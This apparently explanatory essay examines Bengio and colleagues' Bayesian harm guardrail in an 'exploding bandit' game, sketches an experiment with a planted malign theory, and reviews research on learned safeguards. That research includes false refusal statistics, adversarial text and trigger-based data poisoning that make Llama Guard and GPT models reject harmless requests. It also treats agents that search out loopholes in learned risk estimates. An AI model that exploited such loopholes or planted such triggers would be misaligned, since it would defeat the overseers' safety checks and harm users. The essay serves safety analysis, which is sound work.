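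A theory in this game is a list of which features produce reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by giving them equal weight. Occasionally two lists predict the same average rewards for all ten arms, so there can be slightly fewer distinct theories. The agent updates the weights after each reward and chooses arms at random, favoring those it expects to give higher rewards. If it expects one arm to give two units more than another, it is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the first.

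The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds the average reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are the most dangerous. An explosion counts as harm, kills the agent and ends the episode. An episode also ends after 25 steps, or once the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes to compare four guardrails at different values of the harm threshold C. Three were the worst-case, averaging and product rules. The fourth, which they call the cheating guardrail, uses the harm probability from the true theory, so it shows how well a guardrail could do if that theory were known. The proof behind the product rule doesn't apply here, because it requires independent observations and distinct theories.

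The rules of the game determine how dangerous each arm is.

| Arm's average reward | Chance of explosion per step | Chance over 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 1 below | 15.9% | 98.7% |
| 2 below | 2.3% | 44% |
| 3 below | 0.13% | 3.3% |
| 4 below | 0.003% | 0.08% |

With C at 0.1, the cheating guardrail allows only arms that are at least 2 below the limit. An agent that always took the most dangerous allowed arm could die in up to 44 percent of episodes, which is consistent with the moderately high death rate that Bengio and colleagues report at this threshold. They report no deaths when C is small enough, but zero deaths in 10,000 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03 percent.

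With the averaging guardrail, the agent also never died when C was small, and at larger values of C this guardrail differed only slightly from the cheating one. The worst-case guardrail's results depended on the plausibility cut-off α. It rejected almost everything when α was very small, the agent often died when α was large, and in between it behaved much like the averaging guardrail.

Deaths have to be considered together with rewards, because an episode that ends in rejection counts as survival. A guardrail that rejected all ten arms at the first step would prevent every death, but its agent would earn no reward.

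### Where the guarantee applies

Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024. The theorem requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, for 95 percent confidence that the true theory always stays in the plausible set. At an α of 0.0005, the proven confidence is only 49 percent, and from about 0.001 upwards the theorem gives no guarantee.

Before the first step, all the theories have the same weight, so the nth-ranked theory enters the plausible set if n is at most 1/α. If α is below 1/1,024, all 1,024 theories enter. Any α small enough to carry a guarantee therefore makes the guardrail take every theory into account at the start. The same is true of any list of equally probable theories, however long.

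One theory on the list is that all ten features add to the reward. If the guardrail knows the limit, this theory gives every arm its highest harm estimate.

| Arm | True harm probability | Average over all theories | Highest of all theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, 1 pays | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 5 features, 2 pay | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 7 features, 5 pay | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.98 |

With C at 0.1, the averaging guardrail makes the right decision on all three arms. The worst-case guardrail blocks the dangerous arm but also the harmless arm with five features. The product rule starts out equally cautious because, when all weights are equal, the theory with the highest harm probability has the largest product.

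Across randomly generated episodes, about 11 percent of arms would pass the worst-case guardrail's first check at this threshold, and in roughly half of the episodes none would. If the guardrail instead calculated the limit separately under each theory, no arm would ever pass it. Under the theory that no feature pays, all ten arms have an average of zero, so each is exactly at the limit and has a 50 percent chance of exploding.

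An agent that starts with so few arms also learns little. If it can use only the arm with three features, it gets no evidence about the other seven. All 128 possible combinations of those seven features fit the rewards equally well, so the true theory's weight can never rise above 1/128. Theories that overrate the untried arms continue to veto them, as the superstition about the valve does.

The agent needs time to rule out even the theories it can test. If a rival theory overestimates an arm's average by 1, each use of that arm typically divides the rival's weight relative to the true theory's by about 1.65. Starting from equal weight, it takes about 20 uses for the rival to fall below an α of 0.00005, and the episode lasts only 25 steps.

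In this game, the guarantee holds only where the guardrail is nearly useless, at least for an agent that starts without data. The values of α that gave results like averaging are almost certainly above 1/1,024, where the theorem doesn't apply. This is partly because the prior weights are equal and the episodes are short. A designer who collected trusted data beforehand could remove many false theories from the set without changing α.

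Bengio and colleagues also checked how close the worst-case estimate came to the true harm probability. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions. This can happen because, when α is above one half, the plausible set contains only one theory, so taking the maximum over the set adds no protection. At first, that theory is an arbitrary choice from the 1,024. For the arm with seven features, 77 percent of the theories underestimate the harm because fewer than five of those features add to the reward under them.

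The averaging guardrail had favourable conditions because the game draws the true theory at random from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior. This makes the posterior weights well calibrated, which nobody could arrange for a guardrail in the real world. The good results are therefore evidence of how averaging performs with calibrated weights, but not with manipulated ones.

### Planting a malign theory

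No theory in the exploding bandit was built to manipulate anyone. A wrong theory mislabels some features and makes the same mistakes at every step, so it can't predict well for a while and then mislead at a chosen moment. Harm also follows directly from rewards, so two theories that predict the same rewards for an arm must predict the same chance of it exploding. This rules out a theory that fits every observation but raises a false alarm about an arm the agent has already tried. The true theory was also always among those considered.

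A modified version of the game could test the asymmetry directly. The experimenter knows which features produce reward, so they could add a theory that makes the same reward predictions as the true theory but different harm predictions. Observed rewards would then leave the ratio of the two theories' weights where the experimenter set it. The experimenter could vary this ratio along with α and C, and make the added theory predict that every arm except one target is dangerous.

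Three measurements would matter:

- **Blocked actions:** how many arms the guardrail rejects only because of the planted theory, although the true theory allows them.
- **Steering:** how much more often the agent takes the target arm than in a run with the same random numbers but no planted theory.
- **True harm:** how often the bandit explodes.

Some of the expected results are easy to calculate. Suppose three arms pass the check, with averages 2, 3 and 4 below the limit, and the agent has already learned these averages. It would choose them about 51, 31 and 19 percent of the time, and its chance of dying over 25 steps would be about 26 percent. If a planted theory vetoed the two safer arms, that chance would rise to 44 percent. With 10,000 episodes, the sampling error would be about half a percentage point, so the effect would be easy to detect. A planted theory that left only the safest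 arm would reduce the chance of dying to 0.08 percent, so the test has to measure steering separately from harm.

A comparison run should use a theory that vetoes the same number of arms at random, to show how much of the extra harm came from deliberate steering and how much from having fewer arms to choose from.

The planted theory could also understate harm, to test whether it can get a dangerous action approved. Suppose the other theories have lost their weight and the planted theory predicts that the best arm, which explodes half the time, is perfectly safe. With C at 0.1, the averaging guardrail would approve this arm once the planted theory had at least four times the true theory's weight. The worst-case guardrail with α at 0.01 would keep blocking it until the planted theory had more than 99 times the true theory's weight. A different result would point to a mistake in the program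 or the argument.

The game would also need to give the agent a fallback with its own chance of harm, which it must use when every other action is ruled out. At present, a theory that rules out every action reduces the agent's reward but never causes a death. With this change, the experimenter could also measure the damage from forced abstention.

Such a simulation would still use an exact posterior, and the experimenter would still choose the malign theory's weight. It could show what a malign theory does at a given weight, but not how likely one is to get that weight.

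### False alarms in learned safeguards

Learned safeguards raise many false alarms even when nobody attacks them. *AnchorRep* (2026) presents a defence for language models and tests it on 500 requests from FalseReject, an Amazon dataset of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Without the defence, five models refused between 18.0 percent (Mistral) and 39.6 percent (Llama-3) of the requests. With it, Vicuna's refusals rose from 23.6 to 36.4 percent, while Mistral's fell to 10.0 percent. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the dataset's designers chose requests that were likely to cause false refusals.

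An adversary can push the rate much higher. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) studied attackers who want a safeguard to reject a user's legitimate requests. In one set of experiments, the attacker inserts a short text into the template that the user's software adds to every request. The user's questions, which include programming tasks and maths problems, are harmless. Some attackers can inspect the safeguard's parameters, while others see only its answers.

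The targets included three versions of Llama Guard, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and general chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. The success rate is the share of harmless test requests that the safeguard rejected.

| Target | Attacker can see | Text at the end | Text at the start | Text at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Parameters | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
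| Llama Guard 3 | Parameters | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Answers only | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Answers only | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Answers only | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

When attackers had full access to Llama Guard 3, the text they inserted averaged about 34 to 40 characters. Some of it contained fragments of words connected with violence, so the safeguard's reaction was partly justified. But when Zhang and colleagues excluded special characters and a list of toxic words, text inserted at the end still caused 97.6 percent of requests to fail.

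Later versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable than the first, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that developers had paid little attention to false alarms. Text developed against Llama Guard 3 caused 65.8 percent of requests to fail on Llama Guard 2 but only 0.7 percent on GPT-4o. The researchers say GPT-4o resisted the attack because it reasons better, but they didn't test that explanation. These models are all old now, so the rates show that the attack is possible but don't measure how well current safeguards resist it.

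Two existing defences reduced the attack success rate to about 40 percent. On ordinary traffic, however, they lowered the share of harmful requests the safeguards caught to below 30 percent and raised the false alarm rate above 10 percent. A designer who discards the most alarming theories from a worst-case guardrail faces a similar trade-off.

These attacks are only an analogy for malign theories. Llama Guard is a single trained model without a list of theories, posterior weights or a plausible set. The inserted text is an adversarial input, so a guardrail that calculated exactly could be immune to it and still reject harmless actions because of a malign theory.

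Zhang and colleagues' other experiments are closer to the problem of adversarial hypotheses, because they change what the model learns. Ten training examples in which the model refused a harmless request made GPT-3.5 reject 57.4 percent of harmless test requests. With twenty examples, the attacker could make it refuse when an innocuous trigger sentence appeared, and it rejected 77.8 percent of harmless requests containing the trigger. The same attacks made GPT-4o reject 2.3 and 12.5 percent. Like planted evidence, the poisoned examples reach the model through its data. The version with a trigger also resembles a malign theory that behaves well until a chosen moment.

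But the attacker here has to change the behaviour of the whole model, while a malign theory in a worst-case guardrail needs only enough weight to enter the plausible set. Zhang and colleagues also measured only how many requests failed, not what the users did instead, so their results don't cover steering.

Some researchers use false alarms to test or improve safeguards. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes an evaluation that makes harmless requests look suspicious to find where a model refuses needlessly. *DACE* (2026) trains a defending model against an attacking model that produces such requests, to reduce needless refusals. This kind of training could make a learned guardrail block fewer harmless actions. But a malign theory could still veto actions under the posterior that a Bayesian guardrail tries to approximate, and training the network to disregard that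 veto might make it disregard the true theory's predictions of harm too.

### Loopholes in a learned risk estimate

A practical version of the worst-case guardrail would also be a learned system, so its harm estimates would contain errors. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for these errors conservatively and how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit them as loopholes. A loophole would break the one-way property of the exact rule, because the guardrail could then allow an action that is dangerous under the true theory.

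A low average error rate offers little protection if the agent searches for the errors. Suppose the network wrongly approves one dangerous action in 10,000, and the errors are independent. An agent that tried 10,000 dangerous actions would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one loophole, and one that tried 50,000 would have a chance of over 99 percent. Even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, training that rewards it for completing tasks can favour rewarding actions that pass only through a loophole. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on Llama Guard 3 show that accept-or-reject answers alone can be enough to find a safeguard's errors, although the errors they found were false alarms, not false approvals.

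Testing may miss the problem if the testers don't search as hard as the agent does. *AnchorRep* also includes a small test in which attackers tried to get harmful requests past a defended Llama-3 model. None of 25 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 11 percent. The attackers had developed their text against other models, whereas an agent that trained with the guardrail in place would learn from the guardrail's own decisions.

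The network also has to find the relevant theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to sample theories and directing the search towards cautious ones. Sampling only in proportion to weight would take about 61,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of finding a theory whose weight is at the cut-off that the bandit's guarantee requires. A directed search could need far fewer, but a malign theory that predicts certain disaster would be among the easiest to find, while a true theory that gives a dangerous action a moderate harm probability might be harder. An approximation could therefore still block actions because of the malign theory but allow the dangerous action because it missed the true one.

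A safety margin is one way to correct for errors. If a designer could show that the network's estimate is never more than 0.05 too low, rejecting every action with an estimate above 0.05 would keep the true theory's harm probability at or below 0.1, as long as that theory was in the plausible set. But the designer would need a bound on the error for every action the agent might find, and the average error over test cases doesn't provide one. The margin would also make it easier for malign theories to cause vetoes, because a predicted harm probability of 0.06 would be enough.

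The exploding bandit would be a good place to study these errors because the exact answer is available. A researcher could train a network to imitate the worst-case estimate, let the agent learn against it, and count the arms that the network allows but the exact rule rejects. Repeating the experiment with a planted malign theory would show whether the network's errors then let more dangerous actions through.
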